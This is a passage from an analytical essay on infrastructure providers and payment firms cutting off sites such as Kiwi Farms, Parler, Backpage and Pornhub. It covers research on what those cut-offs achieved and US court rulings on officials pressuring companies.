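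EFF at first criticised the block, writing that infrastructure firms are rarely well placed to evaluate harm and that those without consistent answers should focus on providing a reliable service. It changed its mind later in 2022, after the forum had returned without Cloudflare, and decided that it could applaud the refusal to serve "such ghouls" and still want essential infrastructure to be neutral. Reason's *Cloudflare Can Cancel Service to Terrible Websites Like Kiwi Farms* took the stricter view that each step away from neutrality makes things worse for all online speech.

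EFF's second position is more convincing for a site whose owner is as capable as Moon. It also makes the policy of 31 August look like the bigger mistake. If a customer can replace Cloudflare, Cloudflare doesn't need an emergency to justify refusing service, and it didn't need to promise that it would never refuse.

Prince did not say when the block would end. One blogger asked whether Cloudflare would restore the service if Moon removed illegal posts and cooperated with the police. Kiwi Farms was still running without Cloudflare in November 2025, according to Yen.

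### DDoS-Guard, hCaptcha, .top and DiamWall

On the day of the block, Sorrenti said that if the forum came back, the campaign must press the other companies that served it, according to *Cloudflare Blocks Site Linked to Hate After Weeks of Pressure* (Chen and D'Anastasio, 2022). The forum was already back online at a Russian address behind DDoS-Guard.

DDoS-Guard dropped Kiwi Farms on 5 September without mentioning an emergency. The Star's *Second web hosting provider drops harassment site Kiwi Farms* (2022) reported that the company normally restricts a site only in cases such as a court order. TechRadar's *Kiwi Farms dropped by second web hosting provider* reported that this time it acted on users' complaints that the forum broke its acceptable use policy, and thanked the people who had reported it.

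The forum also lost hCaptcha, which supplied its tests for telling human visitors from bots. The company said hateful and violent content violated its terms. Kotaku Australia's *Hate Forum Kiwi Farms Flees to Russian Servers* (2022) includes a tweet about this from 4 September, while Vu and colleagues date the withdrawal to 6 September. The Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, also removed its copies of the forum on 6 September.

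Visitors then moved between spare addresses as each one failed. The provider of kiwifarms.top also withdrew in September. Vu and colleagues date this to 6 September in one passage and 15 September in another, and do not say whether the provider was the registrar or the registry.

DiamWall, a small company that filters attacks, protected the forum for just over four hours in mid-September. Sorrenti tagged its chief executive, Hugo Carvalho, on Twitter and the two spoke privately, TheGamer reported. Carvalho said he had not known about the forum's reputation. He found that it "hosts a lot of revolting content" and was not a good fit for his company. In its statement, DiamWall also said that ending a service because of public pressure is bad policy, but called Kiwi Farms an exception. It later deleted the statement.

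Prince had used the same word as Carvalho but argued the opposite, writing that "revolting content alone" did not create the kind of emergency that required a block. He had tried to confine his exception to an immediate threat to life, but within two weeks DDoS-Guard had dropped the site over user complaints and DiamWall had dropped it out of distaste. Their own terms allowed this, and Cloudflare's narrow reason did nothing to limit them.

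The block also cut off service to a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that shared a hosting company with Kiwi Farms. Kiwi Farms was completely offline, including on Tor, from 19 to 26 September. It then returned behind a filter that Moon had built.

### The transit networks

On 23 October Zayo, a Tier-1 transit network, blocked the forum and took it offline for another week. Three other Tier-1 networks, Lumen, Arelion and GTT, also at times refused to pass on its routes or discarded its traffic. So did Voxility, which in 2019 had cut off the company protecting 8chan.

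Transit networks are the hardest companies in the chain for a website to replace, and they explained themselves least. Vu and colleagues searched repeatedly for statements from the firms that had acted against Kiwi Farms and found four, from Cloudflare, DDoS-Guard, DiamWall and a Greek certificate authority. They attribute the transit blocks to breaches of acceptable use policies, but none of the networks seems to have said publicly what the breach was.

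Public outcry does not explain the timing either. Tweets under the campaign's hashtag had almost stopped by late September, and Sorrenti had announced that Kiwi Farms was dead and that she was moving on. Private complaints to the networks are a more likely cause, though there is no record of them.

Moon responded in December by calling the networks "the digital equivalents of the post office", accusing them of violating European net neutrality, and asking forum users who were their customers to complain. On 14 January 2023 he announced that no Tier-1 network was still blocking the forum. Yen takes this as a sign that pressure can lead networks to restore access as well as cut it off. Moon's campaign may have had that effect, but the networks did not explain why they stopped blocking the forum.

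Later in 2023, another large network, Hurricane Electric, intervened. It had once disconnected hundreds of unrelated sites over a parody. EFF reported that the company was partly denying service to its customer Crunchbits to disrupt traffic to Kiwi Farms, which was several steps removed from Hurricane Electric. The company argued that its policy required customers to police their own customers, and it did not answer EFF's questions.

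EFF had accepted Cloudflare's decision, but it called Hurricane Electric's wrong. A backbone provider has no relationship with the people who post on a distant site and knows little about them, yet its customers may have no other provider to turn to. EFF imagined the attorney general of a state that bans abortion asking a backbone provider to block a site that raises money for people who need abortions. A provider that had already blocked one lawful site would find it hard to refuse.

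EFF also called this kind of blocking "usually a one-way ratchet". The Tier-1 networks are a partial counterexample, because they restored the forum's traffic. However, Hurricane Electric's decision a few months later fits EFF's prediction that a tactic that has worked once will be used again.

Pixel Envy's *Internet Providers Should Not Be Arbiters of Online Speech* made a similar distinction, arguing that Cloudflare, which has many competitors, should be choosier about its customers, while internet providers should stay neutral. It also included an objection from Alejandra Caraballo, a lawyer at Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, that Moon ran his own internet provider. A network that refuses to connect his company is therefore dealing directly with the forum's owner. The objection has less force in Hurricane Electric's case, because its customer was Crunchbits rather than Moon's company.

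### HARICA postpones a revocation

Kiwi Farms also used a certificate for its Tor address, issued by HARICA, a non-profit certificate authority run by Greek universities. HARICA does not check what its customers publish, but it must investigate complaints that someone is using a certificate in breach of the law or HARICA's own rules. It received such a complaint about Kiwi Farms in May 2023.

HARICA's investigation paid particular attention to the Wikipedia article about the forum and to *Blocking Kiwifarms*, in which Prince had asked readers not to see his decision as a precedent (HARICA, 2023). HARICA was most worried about activities that might have led to suicides. On 15 May it told the forum that it would revoke the certificate in three days, and assumed that getting a new one from another authority would be "a trivial task".

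Threats began to arrive within minutes, some aimed at the staff who had written to the forum. HARICA warned that if the harassment continued, it might stop issuing certificates for Tor addresses altogether, which would have hurt every other customer who used them.

One person instead followed the complaints procedure and politely pointed out that only two publicly trusted authorities issued certificates for Tor addresses, and that HARICA was one of them. On 16 May HARICA postponed the revocation and said it would wait for the Greek police to investigate, if they chose to. It kept the right to revoke the certificate later or to refuse a replacement. It said it hoped more authorities would start to offer such certificates.

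HARICA denied that the threats had influenced it. It had reason to deny this even if it was true, since admitting it would have invited more threats. But its stated reason is credible, because it had set the three-day deadline after wrongly assuming that the forum could easily go elsewhere. The stakes were also fairly low, since Tor encrypts connections to its own addresses and the forum could probably have kept its Tor site running without a certificate.

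The case suggests that a company may hold back once it realises that a customer has almost no other supplier, but it is weak evidence that companies usually do. Visa and Mastercard knew that merchants had few alternatives to them and still blocked donations to WikiLeaks for years, and the Tier-1 networks acted against Kiwi Farms without a public explanation. HARICA's procedure let an outsider's argument reach its decision-makers, and as a non-profit it had no shareholders to reassure. Even so, it decided to revoke before considering how few alternatives there were, and it changed course only because a stranger wrote in before the deadline.

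## What the cut-offs did to the sites

Infrastructure firms have often forced websites offline for days or weeks, but rarely for good. The Daily Stormer, 8chan, Gab and Kiwi Farms all returned. Some came back to a smaller audience, which may satisfy those who mainly want fewer people to see a site. Many campaigners wanted less harm to the people a site's users attacked, but nobody has measured well whether the cut-offs achieved this.

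### How Vu and colleagues measured Kiwi Farms

The most detailed evidence is about Kiwi Farms. Vu and colleagues had been copying the forum's public posts for years, so their record starts before the campaign against it. By the end of 2022 they had 10.1 million posts by about 59,200 users, going back to January 2013. They also collected 525,000 messages from the forum's two Telegram channels and 4.6 million posts from Lolcow Farm, its largest rival.

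The researchers used estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, for visits to the forum's six main addresses. They checked Similarweb's reliability against 19 million traffic records they had gathered themselves over six months. The correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean the two series moved exactly in step. Similarweb underestimated traffic, so its figures are a better guide to rises and falls than to totals.

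The researchers then compared the forum's daily activity before and after Cloudflare blocked it on 3 September 2022, using data from July to December. A randomly chosen day after the block had fewer posts than a randomly chosen day before it about 95 per cent of the time. Activity on Lolcow Farm did not change significantly, so a general loss of interest in such forums is unlikely to explain the drop.

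The test treats each day as independent, but busy days tend to follow busy days, so the result is less statistically certain than it appears. This hardly matters because the fall was so large.

### What each withdrawal did

Attacks and network blocks in August interrupted the forum only briefly. Its activity collapsed in September, after several companies had withdrawn in quick succession.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Effect on the forum |
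|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Large DDoS attack | Posts fell about 35 per cent and recovered the next day |
| 27–28 August | An internet provider discarded its traffic | Two silent days, then a quick recovery |
| 3 September | Cloudflare's block | Activity fell about 20 per cent |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard's suspension | Activity fell steeply as the Russian address failed |
| By 18 September | Every address was down, including Tor | No activity for about a week |
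| 23 October | Zayo's block | No activity for another week |
| 22 December | An internet provider discarded its traffic | Activity fell about 70 per cent |

Cloudflare's decision received most of the publicity, but it reduced the forum's activity by only about a fifth, because users could still reach the same content at the Russian address. On its own, the block might have achieved little. The collapse that followed can't be attributed to DDoS-Guard alone, since the forum needed DDoS-Guard only because Cloudflare had left. The two firms withdrew two days apart, and their effects cannot be separated in the data, either from each other or from those of the smaller firms that left over the next fortnight.

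The forum stabilised after its second return, on 30 October, with posts, threads, active users and visits all at about half their earlier level. Vu and colleagues say this may be the best result that even a competent and persistent censor could expect. That may be too pessimistic as a general rule, because few sites have an owner as capable as Joshua Moon. But the forum also faced an unusually large number of companies at once.

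### Who left and who arrived

The researchers divided the forum's members by how much they had written before Cloudflare's block. The 5,159 most active, about 9 per cent of the total, had written 80 per cent of the posts. After the block, 2,529 of these core members (49 per cent) posted again at least once, compared with 6,915 of the 52,430 casual members (13 per cent). The researchers conclude that about 87 per cent of casual members left.

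These percentages overstate the effect of the cut-offs. The 52,430 casual members include everyone in that group who had posted since 2013, and many must have lost interest years before the campaign. The same applies, less strongly, to the core members. A fairer calculation would start with the people still posting in the summer of 2022. The number of people active each day is a better measure, but the researchers put its fall at roughly a half in one place and about 30 per cent in another.

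Users who stayed on the forum posted almost as often as before. Core members went from about 3.5 posts a day to about 3, and casual members stayed at about 2. The forum became quieter because people stopped coming, and the remaining users seem to have kept their enthusiasm.

The forum also gained members, with 1,571 new usernames appearing after the block. Vu and colleagues matched 83 of them to earlier members with rare and very similar names, and counted the other 1,488 as newcomers. Fong-Jones (2023), in *Reverse engineering hate*, a presentation for the campaign group End Kiwi Farms, objected that some "new" users might be old ones who had lost their passwords. Vu and colleagues had considered this and thought such cases were few, because the forum had made members reset their passwords after a security breach and let them keep their accounts. Still, their method would miss a returning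 member who chose a completely different name.

Some of the newcomers had probably heard of the forum because of the block. Worldwide searches for it rose sevenfold. The researchers report in one passage that visits doubled on 4 September, and in another that visits rose by 50 per cent and visitors by 85 per cent. This Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it, lasted only a few days. Similarweb seems to have counted failed attempts to load the site, so some of the extra visitors may have seen only an error.

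Regular users followed the forum from one address to the next. The day after the block, about 60 per cent of its traffic went to the Russian address, and when that failed, visitors tried four others in turn. Meanwhile, many members talked on Telegram. At times in early October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the block. Most of that conversation returned to the forum once the site was stable. There was no significant shift to Lolcow Farm, but a small one could have gone unnoticed because users post there anonymously.

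### Kiwi Farms after 2022

Fong-Jones argued that four months was too short to judge an ongoing campaign. By November 2023 the group's 12 volunteers had worked for 16 months and spent about £100,000 on litigation, and 42 providers had dropped the forum. When mass tweeting stopped working, the volunteers complained to the forum's direct supplier and waited about a week. If the supplier refused to act, they took the refusal to the next company up the chain as evidence.

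That account corrects the academic study's inference, based on the shortage of tweets, that the campaigners had become bored. It also makes private complaints a more likely explanation for the blocks by transit networks, although the presentation does not list the 42 providers or identify which of them acted because of the complaints.

It is unclear, however, whether the campaigners' success lasted. Vu and colleagues write that after further attacks the forum recovered and "at some point" reached the same level of activity as before "the interruption". They give no figures, and by "the interruption" they may mean a later one, when activity had already halved. If they mean the disruption of September 2022, the main measured success of the cut-offs was temporary. The forum then ran mainly on Tor from May to July 2023 and returned to the ordinary web at a new address, where it was unstable at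 first.

Yen, writing for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), used Moon's public messages to trace how he rebuilt the forum. Moon moved about seven terabytes of files to new storage and put servers in front of the main machines to filter out junk traffic. He preferred to own the hardware so that no single hosting company could shut everything down. By March 2023 his filter against attacks was called KiwiFlare. Early versions relied on proof of work, which makes each visitor's computer do a small calculation before the page loads. One reader barely notices the delay, but an attacker who sends thousands of requests needs enough computing power to do thousands of calculations.

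On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare disrupted X, ChatGPT and many other services for several hours. Kiwi Farms stayed online, and Moon boasted about it. This shows that the forum no longer depends on Cloudflare, but it is little evidence that its own defences are strong, because any site that does not use Cloudflare could have stayed up that day. Yen does not think the cut-off simply backfired, since the forum lost traffic and visibility and its new system is fragile in other ways, but worries that repeated cut-offs train a few capable operators to do without the companies that could once restrain them.

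*Replatformization and the expansion of the alt-tech ecosystem on kiwi farms* (Van Schenck, 2026) covers the same rebuilding between 2013 and 2025. Van Schenck argues that it took money, labour, persuasion and new organisations as well as technical skill, and that the effort grew after each cut-off. An earlier conference paper, *Replatformization* (Van Schenck, 2024), gives examples. The forum acquired its own web host and a litigation fund, and in one week of February 2024 its users gave more than $150,000 for lawsuits to defend its infrastructure. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had banned the forum eight years earlier, so those bans had not stopped supporters from sending money.

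Van Schenck's finding that each cut-off produced a larger effort comes from a site that survived. An owner who could not raise $150,000 might have given up, leaving researchers much less to study.

### Where Parler's users went

Other sites also lost visitors after a cut-off. ADL (2023) found that a site's popularity ranking can fall immediately, that recovery takes longer when the cut-off is unexpected, and that some sites never regain their old position. An article published by the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation, reports that the Daily Stormer and several similar sites lost over half their traffic. But the lost visitors may be reading similar material elsewhere, and traffic figures for one site can't show whether they are.

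Parler had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it, and it was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021. The shutdown gave researchers a chance to follow the same people across many sites. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records from people who were paid to let the Nielsen Company track their computers or phones. The records included people who only read posts, whom studies of public messages miss.

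The researchers compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites but spent little or no time on Parler. They needed the second group because the attack on the US Capitol had increased interest in such sites generally, so counting visits before and after Parler's shutdown would not have isolated its effect. For each group, they calculated how much the chance of visiting a site on a given day had changed, then subtracted one change from the other. The result estimates the effect of the shutdown if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Their use of the sites had moved in parallel during December, which supports that assumption.

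| Sites visited | Change on computers | Change on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | Down 7.4 percentage points | Down 17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | Up 10.9 points | Up 15.9 points |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's users moved to sites such as Gab and Rumble, and their total use of fringe sites stayed about the same. The sample included so few Parler users that the study could have missed a modest fall in that total. It also counted Telegram as a fringe site, though many people use Telegram for ordinary messages. Still, the large increases on other sites are strong evidence that closing Parler alone did not make its users give up fringe sites during those six weeks.

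According to *Study Sheds Light on How Deplatforming After the Jan. 6 Riot Impacted...*, TRAILS's summary of another study, people almost stopped sharing links to Parler once it was offline, and interest in Gab grew on Twitter, Reddit and Google. Mainstream social networks were banning users in the same weeks, so Parler's shutdown was only one reason for the move towards Gab.

Parler returned with stricter moderation. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that its users' behavior changed substantially, although they shared more links to questionable sources than before. The study does not cover people who had moved to other sites, so it cannot show whether the stricter rules changed users' behavior or merely drove some users away.

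### A site that closed

MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual images and videos of real people made without their consent, shut down in May 2025. Its operators said a "critical service provider" had permanently stopped serving the site. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied 4chan and two other sites, which they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. They used activity in each site's other pornographic categories to estimate how many deepfake posts or requests there would have been without the new law and the shutdown. The actual numbers were higher than estimated on all three sites and stayed higher, and new contributors joined in on at least one.

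The law and the shutdown came too close together for the researchers to separate their effects. On one site, the increase had begun before either. Better AI image tools could also have increased deepfake posts but not posts in other categories, and the comparison would not remove that growth. The study did not subtract the activity that disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so it does not establish that the total number of deepfakes rose. It does show that plenty of activity continued elsewhere after a leading site shut down. By the researchers' count, the two unnamed sites each already held more deepfake posts than MrDeepfakes.

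### Which companies serve such sites

A site that has been cut off can usually return because another company, often a well-known one, will take it. Han, Kumar and Durumeric (2022), in *On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites*, identified the companies that provided infrastructure to 440 misinformation and hate sites in August and September 2021. Cloudflare served 34.3 per cent of them, compared with 19.6 per cent of a sample of popular sites. GoDaddy was the registrar for 42 per cent, compared with 24 per cent of the sample. Epik, the registrar that accepted Gab and 8chan, had only 3.6 per cent, though that was about 45 times its share of the popular sites.

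Cloudflare's large share probably reflects its free protection against attacks as well as its tolerance of such sites. Of the 151 misinformation sites it served, 23 had publicly reported a DDoS attack. The researchers found dates for 11 of these attacks, and seven of those 11 sites had moved to Cloudflare after the attack, four of them within days.

*No Calm in The Storm* (2021), a paper on the QAnon conspiracy theory, shows a similar pattern. It counts 324 QAnon sites, of which 39 used Cloudflare, 53 used Google and only 11 used VanwaTech, the small company that kept 8kun online. Cloudflare had dropped 8chan two years earlier but was still serving many sites that spread the theory 8chan's users had helped to popularise.

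Most such sites had never had to look for a tolerant supplier. Han and colleagues found few cut-offs of any kind, even by companies whose rules forbade the content. OVH and DigitalOcean both prohibited racially offensive material, yet each served a site labelled as hate speech on the researchers' list. The famous cut-offs were exceptions that usually followed a killing or a public campaign.

ADL's *Keeping the Lights On* (2026) lists violent and extremist sites that use Cloudflare. After ADL reported one of them, the neo-Nazi publisher American Futurist, Cloudflare took action against it and then restored its service. The examples show that Cloudflare continues to serve some very violent extremist sites. ADL chose them to criticise the company, so they can't be used to estimate what share of extremist sites it serves.

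Han and colleagues conclude that sites which lose a host or registrar nearly always find another, but they base this on a few well-known cases. They started with a 2017 list of 826 sites and removed 314 that no longer worked before they began counting. Some of those 314 may have closed after an unreported cut-off. The researchers also note that alternative suppliers tend to cost more, so a small site might not be able to afford one.

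They think a loss of income may hurt a site more than a loss of hosting. Return of Kings, a men's rights site, lost PayPal and almost all its advertising partners. Its owner said traffic had halved from its peak and income had fallen by more than 80%. The site stopped publishing new articles in October 2018. WikiLeaks also suspended publication when it ran short of money, but the Daily Stormer continued on cryptocurrency donations alone.

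### Less harm, or harm elsewhere

The available studies of harm mostly measure hostile language. Vu and colleagues used Google software that scores how toxic or threatening a post is. In the first two weeks after Cloudflare's block, posts by newcomers to Kiwi Farms scored two to two and a half times higher than before for toxicity and for attacks on people's identity. Newcomers' threat scores roughly doubled after the forum returned in late September. All these scores later fell to the level of older members. Hostility among older members had peaked two days after the Twitter campaign began, well before any company withdrew. This supports Prince's claim that the campaign made the forum's users more aggressive.

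Van Schenck argues that rebuilding pushes sites such as Kiwi Farms deeper into "reactionary vitriol". The toxicity scores show no lasting change of that kind, but they cover only four months, and software that rates individual posts could miss a change in a forum's aims. According to TRAILS, when new users arrived on Gab in January 2021, hate speech there rose far above the level of earlier months. People who move after a cut-off can therefore make their new site worse, at least for a time.

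None of this shows whether victims were safer. Halving the number of posts on Kiwi Farms would not necessarily halve harassment, since a few committed members can find an address and publish it. A smaller audience might still reduce harassment if harassers want onlookers. Vu and colleagues had no police reports or complaints from victims to test either possibility.

ADL links users of WatchPeopleDie, a Cloudflare-served forum for videos of real deaths, to at least six attacks in just over two years, in which 12 people died. That is a good reason to investigate the forum, but it does not show that cutting it off would have prevented the attacks. One attacker was also a regular on a large misogynist forum, so he already had another forum to use.

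The best case that the cut-offs reduced harm comes from the groups that marched in Charlottesville in 2017. According to the Social Science Research Council article, they had no meaningful presence at the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and some scholars and activists say losing internet services weakened them. However, the city had also taken legal action against the organisers, and social networks had removed many far-right accounts. The article expresses doubt that the cut-offs worked, because the far right built its own services and now plans in private Telegram chats that researchers cannot follow.

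To study harm, researchers would need to follow the victims as well as the websites. Vu and colleagues suggest starting with the forum posts that disclose people's private details, but checking whether those details are real would be difficult at scale.

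## Officials and campaigners press payment firms, 2015 to 2026

People who want a website to change or close often appeal to Visa and Mastercard, because many sites depend on card payments. Since 2015 the card networks or their partner banks have acted after appeals from a county sheriff, a newspaper columnist and several anti-pornography groups. In the US, the First Amendment limits what officials may do to bring about a cut-off, but private campaigners are free to demand one.

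### A sheriff's letter

Backpage was a classified-ads site with eleven sections, including an "adult" section that carried ads for escorts and strippers. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, believed that this section helped people sell women and children for sex. He had sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost in 2009 because federal law generally does not treat a website as the publisher of its users' ads. In 2015 he turned to the companies that handled Backpage's payments.

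On 29 June Dart wrote to the chief executives and boards of Mastercard and Visa. Posner (2015) went through the letter almost phrase by phrase in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, the federal appeals court's opinion. Dart asked the companies to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads on sites like Backpage. He mentioned financial firms' duty to report suspicious activity, cited the federal money-laundering statute, and asked each company to name within a week someone he could work with. He later admitted that his office had no authority to act against either company. But before he wrote, one of his staff had suggested in a memo that the office remind the card companies of "their own potential liability" and of possible prosecutions and fines.

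A day later, Dart's communications director emailed Visa to give "fair warning" of a press conference the next morning. If Visa cut ties with Backpage that night, he wrote, the sheriff would celebrate the company's change of direction instead of pointing out its links to sex trafficking. One Visa employee told another that these messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". The colleague replied that he had told the director's boss to tone down the threatening language, because anyone could ask to see a public employee's emails.

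Mastercard blocked its cards on Backpage as soon as it received the letter, and Visa followed. Two days after sending it, the sheriff's office announced that Dart's "demand" had compelled both companies to leave. The companies had withdrawn from the whole site, so nobody could use their cards to advertise a flat or a yard sale either.

Backpage sued Dart. The trial judge agreed that the letter could reasonably be read as a threat, but was not convinced that the threat had caused the cut-off. The companies might simply have disliked Backpage's business, and Visa swore in an affidavit that it had never felt threatened. The appeals court reversed the ruling in November 2015. Posner noted that Visa and Mastercard had known for years what Backpage sold and had received complaints from private citizens, but cut it off only after hearing from a sheriff, and then within days. He gave the affidavit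 little weight because no executive would want to admit to being afraid.

Posner also saw a danger in the trial judge's reasoning. An official could combine a threat with a moral denunciation, and the company would then prefer to say it had acted on moral grounds. If courts accepted that explanation, no official would ever lose such a case.

The opinion also explains why Visa and Mastercard gave in to a county sheriff. Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was about $135 million, or about 0.6 per cent of the two companies' combined net revenue of more than $22 billion. They earned only fees on the part that customers paid by card, and an investigation or a week of bad press could easily have cost them more than those fees. The same calculation would lead a card network to drop almost any single merchant that became controversial.

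The court ordered Sheriff Dart and his staff to stop threatening financial firms that might serve Backpage, and to send Visa and Mastercard a copy of the order. It didn't order either company to resume serving Backpage, because Backpage had sued only Dart. A site can therefore prove that an official broke the law and still be unable to accept card payments.

Backpage made its adult ads free. Dart's communications director told reporters that the site could not last without revenue, but it ran for almost three more years, until federal agents seized it in April 2018. Its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money. Dart's suspicions had a sound basis, but his letter, unlike the prosecution, gave the site's owners no chance to defend themselves in court.

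### The line between persuasion and coercion

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the same limit on officials in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a case about insurance. Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance administered by Lockton and underwritten by Chubb and Lloyd's of London. One of these policies, Carry Guard, broke New York law by covering gun owners for intentional crimes.

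In February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Vullo met executives from Lloyd's. According to the NRA's complaint, she raised technical breaches that were common across the market and unrelated to the NRA, and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The NRA alleges that Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent letters to the banks and insurers she regulated, encouraging them to manage the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. An accompanying press release urged them to join the companies that had already cut ties with it. The three insurance firms later admitted breaking the law, paid multimillion-dollar fines and agreed not to offer any NRA-endorsed insurance, even lawful policies.

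The case reached the Supreme Court before any trial, so the judges had to treat the NRA's allegations as true. They ruled unanimously that the allegations described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use the power of her office to make them do so. To bring a claim, a plaintiff must describe conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" intended to punish or suppress speech.

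Courts decide whether a message was a threat by considering the official's power, the official's words and the recipient's reaction. Vullo could open investigations, refer cases for prosecution and negotiate fines, so a regulated company had good reason to take her seriously. Dart had no such power over Visa, but he could ask other agencies to investigate it. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned courts in a separate opinion not to turn such factors into a formal test and overlook the basic question of whether the message was a threat.

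A promise of leniency can also be coercive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* quotes a passage in which the court treats an offer to "look the other way" in return for compliance like a threat to prosecute. The insurance itself was illegal, and Vullo could punish the insurers for that, but not as a means of silencing the NRA.

The judges also said that an official might target a group's insurer or bank rather than the group itself because the supplier cares less about the group's message and is less willing to anger a regulator over it. Posner made a similar point about revenue, as did EFF in observing that complaints work better on suppliers further from a site.

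The NRA's victory brought it no money. In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The court accepted that officials already knew they could not coerce a private party to suppress speech. But it found no clear rule in 2018 against pressing a third party over its business dealings, as opposed to pressing a bookseller or publisher. The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The case had taken almost eight years. The 2024 ruling will make it harder for officials who now press banks in this way to argue that the law was unclear.

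### Proving that an official caused the decision

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks after the NRA case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a much broader complaint about official pressure. Two states and five social-media users had sued dozens of federal officials and agencies, arguing that the government had pushed platforms such as Facebook and Twitter to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections.

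The evidence showed that White House staff had repeatedly questioned Facebook about vaccine misinformation, and one official wrote that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it". Other officials said publicly that the laws protecting platforms might be changed. But the court ruled by six votes to three that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not connected these conversations closely enough to their own posts.

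To get an order against future pressure, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that an official's actions would soon lead a platform to restrict one of them again. If they relied on past restrictions, they had to show that a particular official had pressed a platform about a topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on the same topic. Most of them could not show this. The three doctors, for example, complained about restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn but pointed to White House conversations with Facebook.

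The platforms also had their own reasons to act. They had been removing false health claims for years, and Facebook announced tougher rules on COVID-19 in early February 2021, before the White House staff in the case began to contact it. Facebook had also sometimes refused officials' requests. One plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, came closest to linking past restrictions on her to the government. She still lost, because officials' contacts with the platforms had become much less frequent by the time she sued in 2022.

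The court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully. Its reasoning still makes it much harder for a merchant that loses its payment services to win in court, because banks and card networks nearly always have a commercial reason to drop a controversial customer. WikiLeaks would have faced the same difficulty, since Amazon denied that a Senate inquiry had influenced it. Backpage won using a dated letter, a strategy memo, a boastful press release and Visa's internal messages. A merchant who is told only that its bank has closed the account will usually have no such evidence, and may not even know that an official contacted the bank.

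### A newspaper column and Pornhub

A journalist and campaigners openly pressed payment firms over Pornhub. In December 2020 Nicholas Kristof, an opinion columnist at *The New York Times*, wrote that the pornography site carried videos of rape, of children and of people who had not agreed to appear. Visa and Mastercard opened investigations. Pornhub then banned uploads from unverified users, but both companies cut it off on 10 December, according to Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020). Mastercard said it had confirmed unlawful content on the site, while Visa acted before completing its investigation.

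Mastercard and Visa both worked through banks. Mastercard told the institutions that connected Pornhub to its network to stop accepting its cards there, TechSpot reported. Mastercard's decision applied only to Pornhub, while Visa suspended payments to every site owned by Pornhub's parent company, MindGeek, until Visa finished investigating, according to Gizmodo (2020).

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US group that campaigns against pornography, had met Visa and Mastercard earlier that year and asked them to stop serving the site. CBS News reported that PayPal had already done so in 2019. Visa and Mastercard had known about the complaints for months, so the column explains the timing better than any new discovery.

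The reason they gave was still much stronger than the ones they had given WikiLeaks. Mastercard named a standard and said it had checked the site against it, and the content at issue was evidence of serious crimes. The cut-off also led Pornhub, four days later, to remove every video from unverified uploaders, which was most of its library. Some of the people it hurt had done nothing wrong. Pornhub said the decision was "crushing for the hundreds of thousands of models" who earned their living there, many of whom had verified their identities.

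The card companies also had a legal worry. In July 2022 a federal judge let a woman proceed with a claim against Visa. She said Pornhub had carried sexual videos of her as a child. The following week Mastercard (2022) told banks to suspend the use of its cards at TrafficJunky, which sold advertising on Pornhub, because the ruling had revealed income that Mastercard had not known about. It also reminded banks that any adult site they served must confirm the age and consent of everyone who appeared, and must monitor, block and remove unlawful content. Mastercard wrote these rules and left banks to enforce them, though a legislature could reasonably have written them.

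### OnlyFans announces a ban and drops it

On 19 August 2021 the subscription site OnlyFans said it would ban sexually explicit content from 1 October. Many of its two million creators were sex workers, and some had joined when the pandemic closed their workplaces. OnlyFans said it needed the ban to meet the requirements of banks and payment processors (Arbel, 2021, *OnlyFans reverses explicit content ban after outcry*).

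The site's founder, Tim Stokely, blamed three banks. He said BNY Mellon had rejected every transfer connected to OnlyFans, Metro Bank had closed the company's account in 2019, and JPMorgan Chase was especially aggressive in closing sex workers' accounts, Verdict reported. He said the banks cited "reputational risk", the phrase Vullo had used in her letters. BNY Mellon and JPMorgan declined to comment. Mastercard said it had learned of the ban from the news and that OnlyFans had made the decision itself.

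Stokely and Mastercard could both have been telling the truth, because OnlyFans needed both card networks and banks. Card networks brought in money from subscribers, and banks paid it out to creators, at $300 million a month according to the Jamaica Observer's *OnlyFans reverses sexually explicit content ban* (2021). If the banks refused to make the payouts, OnlyFans could not pay creators even if subscribers' cards still worked.

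Investors may also have influenced the decision. In June OnlyFans had reportedly shown them plans for growth without nudity, and it announced a clean version of the site two days before the ban, according to Fortune (2021). Earlier in August more than 100 members of Congress had written to the Justice Department asking it to investigate the site over sexual videos of children, but there is no evidence that their letter affected any bank's decision.

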